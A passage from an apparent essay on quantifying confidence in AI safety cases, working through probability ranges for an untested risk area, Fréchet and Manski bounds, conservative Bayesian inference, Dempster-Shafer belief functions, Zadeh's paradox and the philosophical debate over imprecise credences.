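- The smallest value is 0.970 × 0 = 0, and the largest is 0.970 × 1 = 0.970.

The test results for A, B and C don't affect the lower probability here, since D could still make S certain to fail however strong those results are. They do limit the upper probability, so the 0.970 that a forgetful developer would report is only the best case.

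A range from 0 to 0.970 is honest, but it gives a decision-maker very little to work with. The experts do know something about D, so suppose they are willing to say that confidence in it should be between 0.80 and 0.99. The product is smallest when D is smallest and largest when D is largest, so the developer only has to calculate the two ends:

0.970 × 0.80 = 0.776

0.970 × 0.99 = 0.961

Liell-Cock and Staton use the same method for a robot that must make two successful moves to reach its goal. If each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the developer thought the figures of 0.99 for A, B and C were too precise, it could also replace them with ranges.

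The whole width of the range for S, 0.970 × 0.19 or about 0.184, comes from D. More tests of A, B and C would narrow a statistical confidence interval, but they couldn't narrow this range, although they could raise the 0.970 slightly. Because the range from 0.776 to 0.961 includes the required confidence of 0.90, the decision-maker needs a rule for acting on ranges before it can approve or block the release.

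### Where the endpoints for D could come from

The upper endpoint of 0.99 is fairly easy to defend. It is the developer's confidence in each tested area, and the developer would struggle to justify more confidence in an untested area.

The lower endpoint needs more argument. One method is to ask several experts separately and take the lowest figure that any of them will defend. Averaging their figures can hide disagreement. If four experts say 0.97 and a fifth says 0.80, the average is 0.936, which is enough to bring S above 0.90 without showing that anyone disagreed. The drawback of taking the lowest figure is that one unusually pessimistic expert can determine the result, so the developer should publish that figure with the reasons for it.

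Engineers also take the endpoints of a range from the records of similar systems. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) did this for an underwater vehicle that finds and turns valves. They propose taking ranges for its behaviour from experts, laboratory simulations and earlier missions of the same kind. Each range also has a weight, the number of imaginary observations it counts as.

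For example, they put the probability that the vehicle moves out of muddy water at its next step between 0.1 and 0.4, and gave that range a weight of 100 to 300 observations. After data from 49 simulated missions, the range narrowed to between 0.27 and 0.33, which included the simulation's true value of 0.3. If the data fall outside the original range, their method can widen the range, which warns the operator that the experts may have been wrong.

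The final range can also exclude the true value. In their simulation, they set one of the other probabilities to 0.001. Its range initially had 0.001 as its lower end, but the data narrowed the range to 0.0014–0.0032.

The developer in the four-area example has no data from D to correct its experts' range, so the range will stay the same until someone builds a test. The argument for the lower endpoint of 0.80 therefore matters more than it would in the vehicle's case. For S to be at least 0.90 across the whole range, that argument would have to support a lower endpoint of at least 0.928.

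### Dropping the assumption of independence

The developer can avoid assuming that the four areas are independent by using Fréchet bounds, which mathematicians name after Maurice Fréchet. For two claims X and Y, the encyclopedia gives them in this form:

- The probability that both are true is at most the smaller of their two probabilities.
- It is at least the sum of their probabilities minus 1, or 0 if that sum is negative.

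For four claims, the developer subtracts 3 instead of 1. To see why this works, imagine 100 equally likely possibilities for what the model is like. With D at its lower endpoint, the model is dangerous in A in one of the 100, in B in one, in C in one and in D in 20. In the worst arrangement, none of these overlap. The model is then dangerous somewhere in 23 possibilities and safe in the other 77, so S is 0.77. The formula gives the same answer:

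0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.80 − 3 = 0.77

When D is at its upper endpoint, the model is dangerous in each area in 1 of 100 possibilities. In the best case, that possibility is the same one for every area. The model is then safe in every area in the other 99, so S is 0.99.

The lower bound is the same as the sum-of-doubts rule. The table compares the ranges with and without independence, and also includes the single figure of 0.95.

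| What the developer assumes about D | S if the areas are independent | S under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.970 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Between 0.80 and 0.99 | 0.776 to 0.961 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| Exactly 0.95 | 0.922 | 0.92 to 0.95 |

Dropping the independence assumption hardly changes the lower probability, because the doubts about A, B and C are small and would rarely overlap with the doubt about D. It raises the upper probability more. Being safe in three areas probably makes a model more likely to be safe in the fourth. If so, S is at least as high as the product in every case, and the range becomes 0.776 to 0.99.

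### When tests cover only part of a system's use

The developer may want to state a rate of harm instead of its confidence that a claim is true. Suppose it has tested the kinds of request that make up 90% of a model's use, where the harm rate is at most 0.001, but has tested nothing in the other 10%. What can it say about the overall harm rate?

The economist Charles Manski worked out how to answer questions of this form. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003), he considers a random sample of people in which some outcomes are missing, as happens when some people don't answer a survey. He begins with what the data show before anyone makes an assumption about the missing part. The overall rate is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

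overall rate = (tested rate × tested share) + (untested rate × untested share)

The tests give the developer a limit on the tested rate, and it knows both shares. It knows nothing about the untested rate except that, like any rate, it lies between 0 and 1. The highest possible overall rate is therefore:

0.001 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1009

This limit is about 100 times the rate in the tests. Nearly all of it comes from the untested 10% of use, so further testing of the other 90% can't lower it much. Even if the developer proved that the rate in the tested 90% was zero, the overall rate could still be 0.1. To get the limit down to 0.002 without assuming anything about untested use, the developer would have to extend its tests to 99.9% of use.

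The alternative is to assume something about the untested part. If the developer assumes that the untested rate is at most 0.01, ten times the limit for tested use, the calculation becomes:

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0019

If a safety case assumes that untested use is no more harmful than tested use, the upper limit on the whole system's harm rate is 0.001. Developers make this assumption, usually without stating it, whenever they quote a test result as the harm rate of the whole system.

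| Assumption about the untested 10% | Highest overall harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1009 |
| Harm rate of at most 0.01 | 0.0019 |
| Harm rate no higher than in tested use | 0.001 |

Manski calls the trade-off in this table the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". He also points out that the data can't refute an assumption about the missing part, so no test on the 90% could contradict the developer's claim that the rate in the other 10% is at most 0.01. A reviewer has to judge that claim on other grounds, such as how similar the untested requests are to the tested ones. Manski adds in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that richer data can ease the problem, which for the developer would mean testing some of that 10%.

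The nuclear analysts' bounding method uses the same arithmetic. It failed for S, but it works for an overall harm rate because the formula multiplies the worst case by the untested share, which is only 0.1.

That share may not stay at 0.1 if some users are trying to do harm, because attackers who find that the model refuses them in tested areas will try others. If their attempts raised the untested share to 0.2, the limit under the 0.01 assumption would rise from 0.0019 to 0.0028, and the limit with no assumption from 0.1009 to 0.2008. A developer that uses Manski's bounds for deliberate misuse should choose shares that allow for this shift, rather than copy them from records of ordinary traffic.

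### Conservative Bayesian inference

Manski's method needs no prior beliefs, whereas a Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before testing. Assessors of safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, can seldom justify a full prior. They may be able to defend a claim like "I am 90% confident that this program never fails", but not exactly how the remaining 10% is spread over the other possible failure rates.

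In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. Many priors are consistent with these partial beliefs, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe them as a credal set. The assessor updates every prior in the set on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

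Suppose an assessor is 0.9 confident that a system never fails, and it then completes 100 runs without a failure. She wants an upper limit on the probability that the next run fails. Before these runs, that limit was 0.1, because a system that can fail might fail every time.

The worst prior turns out to be simple. It puts probability 0.9 on a failure rate of zero and the other 0.1 on a single rate, q. The only question is which q is worst, and the answer is neither a very high nor a very low one:

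| Failure rate q of a faulty system | Chance that it passes 100 runs | Probability that the system is faulty, after the runs | Probability that the next run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.000003 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.039 | 0.0004 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 0.091 | 0.00009 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 0.099 | 0.00001 |

A system that fails once in ten runs would almost certainly have failed during the tests, so the clean result practically rules it out. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs would probably have passed, but it is unlikely to fail on the next run. The greatest risk comes from a system that fails about once in 100 runs, because it fails often enough to matter but still has a fair chance of passing the tests.

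Zhao and colleagues, who used the method for their underwater vehicle's rare catastrophic failures, give a formula that avoids the search for q. If θ is the confidence that the system never fails and n is the number of clean runs:

probability that the next run fails ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ × (n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ = 0.9 and n = 100, the limit is 0.111 / 101 × 0.370, or about 0.0004. It is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs, so 1,000 clean runs would lower it to about 0.00004.

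Most of the reassurance comes from combining the test results with the prior confidence. After the same 100 clean runs, someone who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would put the probability of failure on the next run at 1 in 102, which is about 24 times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain aircraft certification this way. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers combine feasible testing with well-founded prior confidence that the software has few or no critical faults.

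Bloomfield and Rushby insist that the prior confidence needs its own justification. If the assessor had started with 0.5 instead of 0.9, the formula would give a limit nine times higher. In an inability argument, the prior is the developer's confidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Because AI developers have no specification to check the model against, they have much less support for this prior than an aircraft engineer has for theirs.

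### How conservative is the worst case?

Assuming the worst can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad compare two assessors who want to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. The first uses a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, and needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. The second keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and anything higher. She needs 46,861 demands without a failure because she assumes the worst about how the probability is spread within each range.

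A failure during testing can be even worse. In the example with 0.9 confidence, a single failure would raise the upper limit on the probability that the next run fails from 0.0004 to 1. The failure refutes the assessor's belief that the system never fails, and she made no claim about how often a faulty system fails. It might fail nearly every time, even if it has succeeded 1,000 times so far. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as reflecting only how little she was prepared to claim. To avoid it, she would need evidence for a further belief, for example that the failure rate is very probably tiny even if it isn't zero.

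Calling a prior "conservative" can also mislead, because the worst prior depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one question to answer another will err towards optimism.

For example, suppose the assessor uses the 100 clean runs to work out how confident she can be that the failure rate is no higher than 0.001. Reusing the prior from the table, with q at 0.01, gives 0.96. But the worst prior for this question puts q just above 0.001, where a faulty system is most likely to have passed the tests, and that gives only 0.91. A safety case that gives a conservative figure should therefore state which claim the figure is conservative about.

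### Why clean runs don't cover other kinds of use

The calculation assumes that the 100 runs are independent and randomly sampled from the use that the claim covers. Salako and Muhammad say that software failures are often correlated, and cite earlier work in which small departures from independence made a large difference. The assumption of random sampling is a particular problem for AI developers, since evaluators usually write their own test prompts instead of sampling them from real use.

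Suppose again that 90% of a system's use is of a kind the assessor can test and 10% is of a kind she can't. Her 0.9 confidence that the system never fails covers both kinds, but all 100 clean runs come from the kind she can test.

The worst prior now assigns its 0.1 probability to a faulty system that never fails on the cases that can be tested and always fails on the others. Such a system passes all 100 runs, just as a perfect system does, so the clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability that the system is faulty therefore stays at 0.1, and would do so even after a million clean runs.

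The next run on the untested kind of use may therefore fail with a probability of up to 0.1, the same limit as before the tests. Since that kind makes up 10% of use, the limit over all use is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. This is about 25 times the 0.0004 that the assessor would report if she mistook her 100 runs for a sample of all use. If her prior confidence had covered only the testable kind, she would have no limit on failures in the other 10%, and the overall limit would be about 0.1, close to Manski's result with no assumptions.

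For the same reason, clean results in A, B and C don't change the probability for D unless the developer can argue that the areas are connected. If the developer could show that a model that is safe in those three areas has at least a 0.95 chance of being safe in D as well, the lower probability of S would rise from 0.776 to 0.922 without anyone testing this model in D. The most direct evidence for such a connection would come from testing other models in all four areas, which nobody can do until a test for D exists.

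## Belief and plausibility as separate measures

When an expert chooses a range from 0.80 to 0.99 for area D, a reader can't tell from the range what evidence she had. In Dempster-Shafer theory, an analyst derives a similar pair of numbers by distributing a total weight of 1 according to the evidence. She puts some of the weight on the claim and some on its denial, and leaves the rest on neither to represent ignorance. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*.

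### A die with three unseen faces

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) explains the theory with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Lohn asks how strongly this evidence supports the claim that the next roll will show a star.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a fair six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a claim is the total weight of the evidence that implies it. For the claim that the die will land on a star, belief is 1/6, because only one face certainly has a star. Plausibility is 1 minus the belief in the claim's denial. The two blank faces give the denial a belief of 2/6, so the claim's plausibility is 4/6. The three unseen faces leave a weight of 3/6 that supports neither the claim nor its denial. If you had to give one probability, you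 might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star, but that assumes the unseen faces resemble the others. A developer makes a similar assumption when it quotes a test result for untested use.

The theory also applies to testimony. In one of Shafer's examples, his friend Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, tells him that a limb fell on his car. His belief that it did is then 0.9. An unreliable person may still be right, so the other 0.1 does not count against the claim, and its plausibility is 1.

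Lohn writes an expert's view of an AI catastrophe as a triplet of the weight for catastrophe, the weight against it, and ignorance. He applies this to a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in which a "concerned" group put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. The 0.25 is equally consistent with [0.25, 0.75, 0], which would mean the experts have weighed all the evidence and find catastrophe fairly implausible, and with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which would mean they know almost nothing.

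The two groups could even have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. With [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics, their probabilities still differ by a factor of 250. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups think this, and nobody asked them. He mainly proposes that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is for a risk and, separately, how strong it is against.

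### The weights for area D

Suppose the developer's experts put 0.80 of the weight for D on "safe", 0.01 on "unsafe" and 0.19 on neither. For A, B and C, the test results put 0.99 on "safe" and 0.01 on "unsafe". The areas are independent, so the developer can multiply:

- The evidence supports S only where it points to "safe" in all four areas, which gives 0.970 × 0.80 = 0.776.
- It leaves S open where A, B and C are safe and D is undecided, which gives 0.970 × 0.19 = 0.184.
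- The remaining 0.039 counts against S, because one unsafe area is enough to make S false.

Belief in S is therefore 0.776, and the plausibility of S is 1 − 0.039, or 0.961. The table also shows what the weights would be if the developer had no evidence about D, and the weights for the second developer, whose tests were weaker but covered all four areas.

| Case | Weight for S | Weight against S | Weight on neither |
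|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement on D | 0.776 | 0.039 | 0.184 |
| No evidence on D | 0 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| All four areas tested, 0.98 each | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0 |

Unlike the single probability of 0.922, the weights show which developer has the gap.

### When the two theories part

Belief and plausibility for S equal the lower and upper ends of the probability range. Someone who learned everything about D would have to divide the uncommitted 0.19 between "safe" and "unsafe". D's probability would then range from 0.80, if all 0.19 went to "unsafe", to 0.99, if it all went to "safe". Dempster originally interpreted the two measures as lower and upper probabilities. Every assignment of weights corresponds to a credal set in this way.

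Some probability ranges can't be expressed as belief-function weights, as Pearl (1990) showed in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. Suppose a developer has confidence 0.5 in each of two claims, X and Y, and doesn't know how they are related. There are four combinations (both true, only X, only Y, neither), and any one of them might be impossible, so each has a lower probability of 0 and gets no weight of its own. X covers two of the combinations, so its 0.5 must be assigned to that pair as a whole. The same is true of Y, the denial of X and the denial of Y, so the weights would add up to 2, but they must total 1. A developer that drops the independence assumption may therefore know something that a range can express and weights can't.

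The theories also differ in how they handle new evidence. In a puzzle that Pearl discusses, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. A jailer who knows which one is guilty names prisoner 2 as innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. If he would always have named prisoner 3, prisoner 1 must be innocent. If he would always have named prisoner 2, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty is now 1/2. That probability can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

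Dempster-Shafer theory gives exactly 1/2. Prisoner 1's guilt is compatible with either answer, so all of its weight remains. The weight on prisoner 3 also remains, while the weight on prisoner 2 is removed. The result no longer reflects ignorance about the jailer, although nobody learned anything about him. If he had named prisoner 3 instead, belief in prisoner 1's guilt would also have risen from 1/3 to 1/2. It is hard to see why anyone should wait for the answer when either one will move them to 1/2. The danger in a safety case is that an unrelated update could remove a known gap from the figures in the same way.

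### Combining two experts

Dempster's rule is the theory's standard method for combining independent sources. Suppose a second expert looks at D and gives the same weights as the first. The analyst multiplies every weight from one expert by every weight from the other and puts each product on whatever the pair jointly implies:

| | Second expert: safe (0.80) | Second expert: unsafe (0.01) | Second expert: neither (0.19) |
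|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: safe (0.80) | Safe, 0.64 | Contradiction, 0.008 | Safe, 0.152 |
| First expert: unsafe (0.01) | Contradiction, 0.008 | Unsafe, 0.0001 | Unsafe, 0.0019 |
| First expert: neither (0.19) | Safe, 0.152 | Unsafe, 0.0019 | Neither, 0.0361 |

She then discards the contradictions, which have a total weight of 0.016, and divides the remaining weights by 0.984 so that they add up to 1 again. The weight on "safe" becomes 0.944 / 0.984, or 0.959. Belief in S rises from 0.776 to 0.931, above the 0.90 that the decision-maker requires, even though nobody has tested D.

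The arithmetic is right if the experts are independent in the sense that Dempster's rule requires. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (Wilson, 1993; online 2013) describes Shafer's justification for the rule, which compares each piece of evidence to a true message in a code that the sender picked at random. Two pieces of evidence are independent if they resemble messages from senders who picked their codes separately. Wilson objects that it will often be very hard to say whether real evidence is like this. Two experts who have read the same papers about earlier models, and have no test results, are surely not independent in this sense.

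Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts have interpreted the same evidence differently. With two experts, the analyst multiplies their weights for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pooling two identical triplets returns the same triplet, so belief in S stays at 0.776. This is the better method for D.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh attacked the rule with an example that people still argue about. Two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) goes through the calculation:

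- The contradictions are 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999.
- The doctors agree only on the tumour, with weight 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- Dividing by 1 − 0.9999 gives the tumour a weight of 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1.

Under the combined diagnosis, a brain tumour is certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The same problem could arise on a safety panel. If one reviewer is almost sure that a model is harmless, another is almost sure that it is severely dangerous, and each puts 0.01 on "moderately dangerous", the rule makes moderate danger certain.

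One defence of the rule is that its result follows from the doctors' judgements. The first put no weight on concussion and the second put none on meningitis, so if both are completely reliable, only the tumour is left. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) points out that the rule assumes fully reliable sources. The usual remedy is to discount each source before applying the rule. An analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable multiplies the expert's weights by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. In Lohn's example, [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

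If the analyst discounts each doctor's report slightly, treating it as 99% reliable, belief in a tumour drops from 1 to about 0.015, and belief in meningitis and in concussion is 0.49 each. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which follows a reply by Rolf Haenni, reworks the case and likewise leaves the tumour with a plausibility of only 0.019. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original problem open. The objection is fair, but the original inputs assume that the doctors can't be wrong, and no calculation should assume that of doctors or safety reviewers.

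An analyst can rarely tell a 99% reliable source from a perfect one, yet that choice decides the diagnosis.

Under Yager's variant of Dempster's rule, the analyst assigns contradictions to ignorance instead of discarding them. Combining the two doctors' opinions this way gives 0.0001 to a tumour and 0.9999 to ignorance, which reflects their disagreement but doesn't help diagnose the patient. The two rules give closer results when experts disagree less. For two experts with [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], Lohn gets a belief in catastrophe of 0.042 from Dempster's rule and 0.03 from Yager's. The plausibilities are further apart, at 0.042 and 0.32.

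Philippe Smets proposed leaving the weight from contradictory evidence on "none of the listed answers". That would suit a list of hazards that might be incomplete, though Wilson replies that the analyst could instead add "something else" to the list at the start.

Zadeh's own answer was that some sources should not be combined at all. In Zadeh and Ralescu's *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1986; online 2013), two sources are not combinable if one puts weight on an answer that the other rules out completely, as both doctors do. However, checking for conflict doesn't catch every problem. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses a case with two other, equally reliable doctors, where the second doctor's opinion has no effect on the combined result whether the conflict is high or low.

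### A confidence model for safety cases

Engineers applied the theory to safety arguments well before AI developers wrote any. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) treat confidence in a claim as the weight on it and lack of confidence as uncommitted weight. They set the weight against every claim to 0, so plausibility is always 1. If confidence in a claim is 0.80, the other 0.20 is uncommitted.

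This simplification allows the use of ordinary Bayesian network software, but it removes the distinction between evidence against a claim and a lack of evidence, which matters when an evaluation is known to be missing. If the model had failed a test for D, confidence in D would be low and the rest would count as ignorance. The figures could be the same if nobody had run a test.

The analyst combines claims in two main ways. Where two claims independently support a third, they multiply the doubts, as Bloomfield and Rushby do for diverse evidence. Where a conclusion needs several claims together, the analyst gives each claim a weight between 0 and 1 for how much its absence should lower confidence in the conclusion. With every weight at 1, the four-area example reduces to the product rule, and confidence of 0.01 in D gives confidence of about 0.01 in S. Lowering D's weight to 0.5 raises confidence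 in S to 0.43 and masks the low confidence in D, the same kind of masking that Graydon and Holloway found in other methods.

Guiochet and colleagues don't consider a confidence of exactly 0, because they expect authors to remove any unsupported element from the argument. This is bad advice for a known gap, because removing D would return the developer's figure to 0.970, as if the developer had never noticed that D mattered.

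Their sensitivity analysis is more useful. The analyst sets one input at a time to 0 and then to 1, keeps the others fixed, and sees how much the conclusion changes. With D at 0.80, perfect confidence in A would raise S only from 0.776 to 0.784, while perfect confidence in D would raise it to 0.970. The team's software took only a few minutes to compute a 65-node network for a robot that helps patients walk. They did not settle where the confidence figures should come from.

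### Acting on two figures

A decision-maker who wants one probability has to convert the weights back, and there is no agreed way to do it. Lohn's formula divides the weight for a claim by the weight for and against it together. For D this gives 0.80 / 0.81, or 0.988, and S comes out at 0.958. But weights of 0.08, 0.001 and 0.919 also give 0.988, so the formula hides the very ignorance that the triplet was meant to show. (Lohn uses it to explain how different triplets can lie behind one stated probability, not to approve releases.)

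Pearl converts the weights into likelihoods instead. The weight compatible with "safe" totals 0.99 and the weight compatible with "unsafe" totals 0.20, so he would treat the evidence as about five times (0.99 / 0.20) as probable if the model is safe in D as if it is dangerous. Someone who began at 0.50 for D would end with 0.83 for D and 0.81 for S. The choice of conversion determines whether the decision-maker approves the release.

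Pearl argues against basing decisions directly on belief, because it measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin. Paul has an even chance of winning, but his belief that he will win is 0, because neither side of the coin guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. Telling him the filling, whichever it is, would raise his belief to 1/2. If he acted on belief, he would pay to learn the filling even though knowing it wouldn't change his chance of winning.

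Belief suits a safety case better than it suits a bet, because the developer carries the burden of proof. Belief measures how far the evidence establishes S, which is close to what the reviewer has to decide. But belief is still the wrong figure for calculating expected harm, because that calculation should treat an untested model that is probably safe as probably safe.

The weights are no easier to get right than probabilities. Lohn concedes that both are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But he thinks it may sometimes be easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of her claim.

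I would still want the developer to publish the weights, especially the weight against S. Belief of 0.776 falls short of the 0.90 bar whether the remaining 0.224 counts against S or is mostly ignorance. If it counts against S, the developer has found signs of danger and should change the model or its safeguards. In the four-area example, 0.184 of the 0.224 is ignorance about D, so the developer should first look for evidence about long operations.

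## Arguments for and against probability ranges

A developer that reports a range of 0.776 to 0.961 for S, instead of the single value 0.922, shows the decision-maker that some evidence is missing. Many Bayesians think the range is a mistake. They hold that a rational person always has a single probability for a claim, however little she knows about it. Philosophers have argued over this for decades. Some of the objections to ranges would matter in a real safety case, but others apply only to someone who knows nothing at all.

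### The argument from indefinite evidence

The main argument for ranges has three premises. Applied to the four-area example, they are:

1. A belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it.
2. Because nobody has tested area D, the evidence about D is indefinite.
3. A single probability is a definite belief.

If all three are true, the developer claims too much when it gives a single probability for D, or for S, which depends on D.

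The idea that belief should match evidence has wide appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Scott Sturgeon's version, that "evidential precision begets attitudinal precision" and imprecise evidence an imprecise attitude. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, imagines giving someone every computer and brain upgrade she could want. She would still seem to go wrong if she had a very precise degree of belief, so the trouble lies in the evidence and not in her powers of reasoning. (Elga describes this intuition only to reject it, because of the bets that people with ranges might turn down.)

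The philosopher James M. Joyce, whose defence of ranges most critics address, bases his argument on the contrast between a coin known to be fair and one of unknown bias. He thinks a theory of belief should represent this difference in evidence directly, so he assigns heads a probability of 0.5 for the fair coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the other.

A single probability function can also imply surprisingly detailed opinions. Someone who treats every possible bias of the unknown coin as equally likely must think that every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely in 100 tosses. She therefore gives "fewer than 20 heads" a probability of exactly 20/101, although she knows nothing about the coin. A developer with confidence of 0.95 in D must think the model is exactly 19 times as likely to be safe there as dangerous. Mark Kaplan calls this false precision. He argues that if someone insists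 on a number and you say 0.8, their insistence hasn't given you a reason to choose 0.8.

A missing test doesn't always leave the evidence indefinite. Suppose other developers had tested 200 similar models in area D and found 190 of them safe. A probability of 0.95 that this model is safe in D would then be well supported, even though nobody had tested it there. A doctor can likewise give a precise probability that an untested patient has a disease if she knows how common it is among similar patients. In the four-area example, nobody has tested any model in D, so no such record exists and the premise about area D holds.

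### Judgement or measurement

A Bayesian can reject the demand that belief match the evidence in this way. A probability of 0.95 expresses how the developer has weighed everything it knows, including how little that is, and determines which bets the developer would accept. It differs from a thermometer reading of 36.85 degrees, which leads readers to assume that the thermometer can distinguish 36.85 from 36.90. Someone can be certain that she would pay 95p for a bet that returns £1 if she wins, and equally certain that her reasons are weak. Carr (2019) defends precise probabilities against the charge that they commit people to too much, and argues that indeterminate evidence doesn't require ranges.

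Miriam Schoenfield argues that the evidence always supports a precise probability but that people, with their limited powers of calculation, needn't always have one. That is plausible for a hard sum but less so for D, where the experts couldn't decide between 0.93 and 0.96 by any amount of calculation.

The Bayesian reply works better for a person's private opinions than for a safety case. The developer has to convince a reviewer who assumes the system is unsafe, so the reviewer will naturally read each number as a claim about what the evidence supports. The developer can correct that reading only by adding something to the number, and by doing so accepts that the number alone is not enough.

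A developer is also a group, so it may be unclear whose judgement a single probability represents. Suppose two experts estimate whether a model can break into a network and whether it can stay hidden there. Both think the two abilities are independent, but one gives each ability a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both abilities together are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18, or about 0.28. But their average for each ability alone is 1/2, which would give 0.25 for both together if the abilities were independent. Averaging their opinions therefore implies that the abilities are linked, which neither expert believes. A credal set containing both opinions avoids this problem.

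Defenders of ranges also say that a single probability leaves no room for suspending judgement. Franz Huber measures how far the evidence fails to bear on a claim by the weight assigned to neither the claim nor its denial. For S, this weight is 0.184. With a single probability it is always 0, even when no evidence bears on the claim.

Bayesians reply that they can suspend judgement by spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, but the result may depend on how they describe those possibilities. Suppose all anyone knows is that a model would need between one and four days for an intrusion. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two days is 1/3. Expressed as a speed, the same range runs from a quarter of an intrusion to one intrusion per day. If every speed is equally likely, the chance of more than half an intrusion per day, which is the same event,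 is 2/3. Jake Chandler uses this kind of example against precise probabilities. A range from 1/3 to 2/3 would at least include both answers.

The difference between thin and ample evidence also affects what people choose. Ellsberg's urn holds red, blue and yellow marbles, and only the share of red ones is known. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both preferences, because the first makes sense only if blue is less probable than red and the second only if it is more probable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people may suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the urn. Readers of a safety case could reasonably have a similar suspicion about a developer that chose which tests to run.

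### Why 0.80 and not 0.78?

If the evidence about D is too indefinite to support a probability of exactly 0.95, it seems too indefinite to support a lower endpoint of exactly 0.80. The developer could put a range around each endpoint, but those ranges would need endpoints too. Jon Williamson compares this to an "uncertainty escalator" and argues for stopping at the single probability.

The encyclopedia's answer is that a theory of belief should be only as complicated as the problem requires. Similarly, a person predicting the tides has to account for the moon's gravity but not Venus's, while a person calculating a cannonball's path can ignore both. Analysts therefore have a reason to use a range where a single number would hide something important, but they need ranges of ranges only if those would reveal something more.

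In a safety case, the claim that confidence in D should be at least 0.80 takes less evidence to defend than the claim that it should be exactly 0.95, because it is weaker. Experts who are unsure about 0.80 can lower it to 0.75, which makes the range safer but less informative. A single number cannot be made safer this way, because raising or lowering it may make it worse.

This doesn't get rid of the arbitrariness, though. If the decision-maker looked only at the lower endpoint for S, approval would depend on whether the experts set the lower endpoint for D just above or just below 0.928, and they could hardly justify such a fine distinction. This objection applies fully to a gap in a single area, and the developer can only answer it by publishing its reasons for the endpoint.

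### Starting from complete ignorance

Suppose the developer claims to know nothing about D and gives it the vacuous range from 0 to 1. Someone then builds the test described earlier, which a safe model always passes and which catches a dangerous one 90% of the time. The model passes. Every function in the credal set updates in the usual way. If p was its probability that the model is safe in D, the new probability is:

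p / (p + 0.10 × (1 − p))

A function that started at 0.50 moves to 0.91. But one that started at 0 stays at 0, and one that started at 1 stays at 1, so the range is still from 0 to 1. Removing the two extremes doesn't help. For any new value, however low, some starting value leads to it, because the credal set contains values as close to 0 as anyone likes. More passes don't help either:

| Range for D before testing | After one pass | After two passes | After four passes |
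|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.092 to 0.999 | 0.503 to over 0.999 | 0.990 to over 0.999 |
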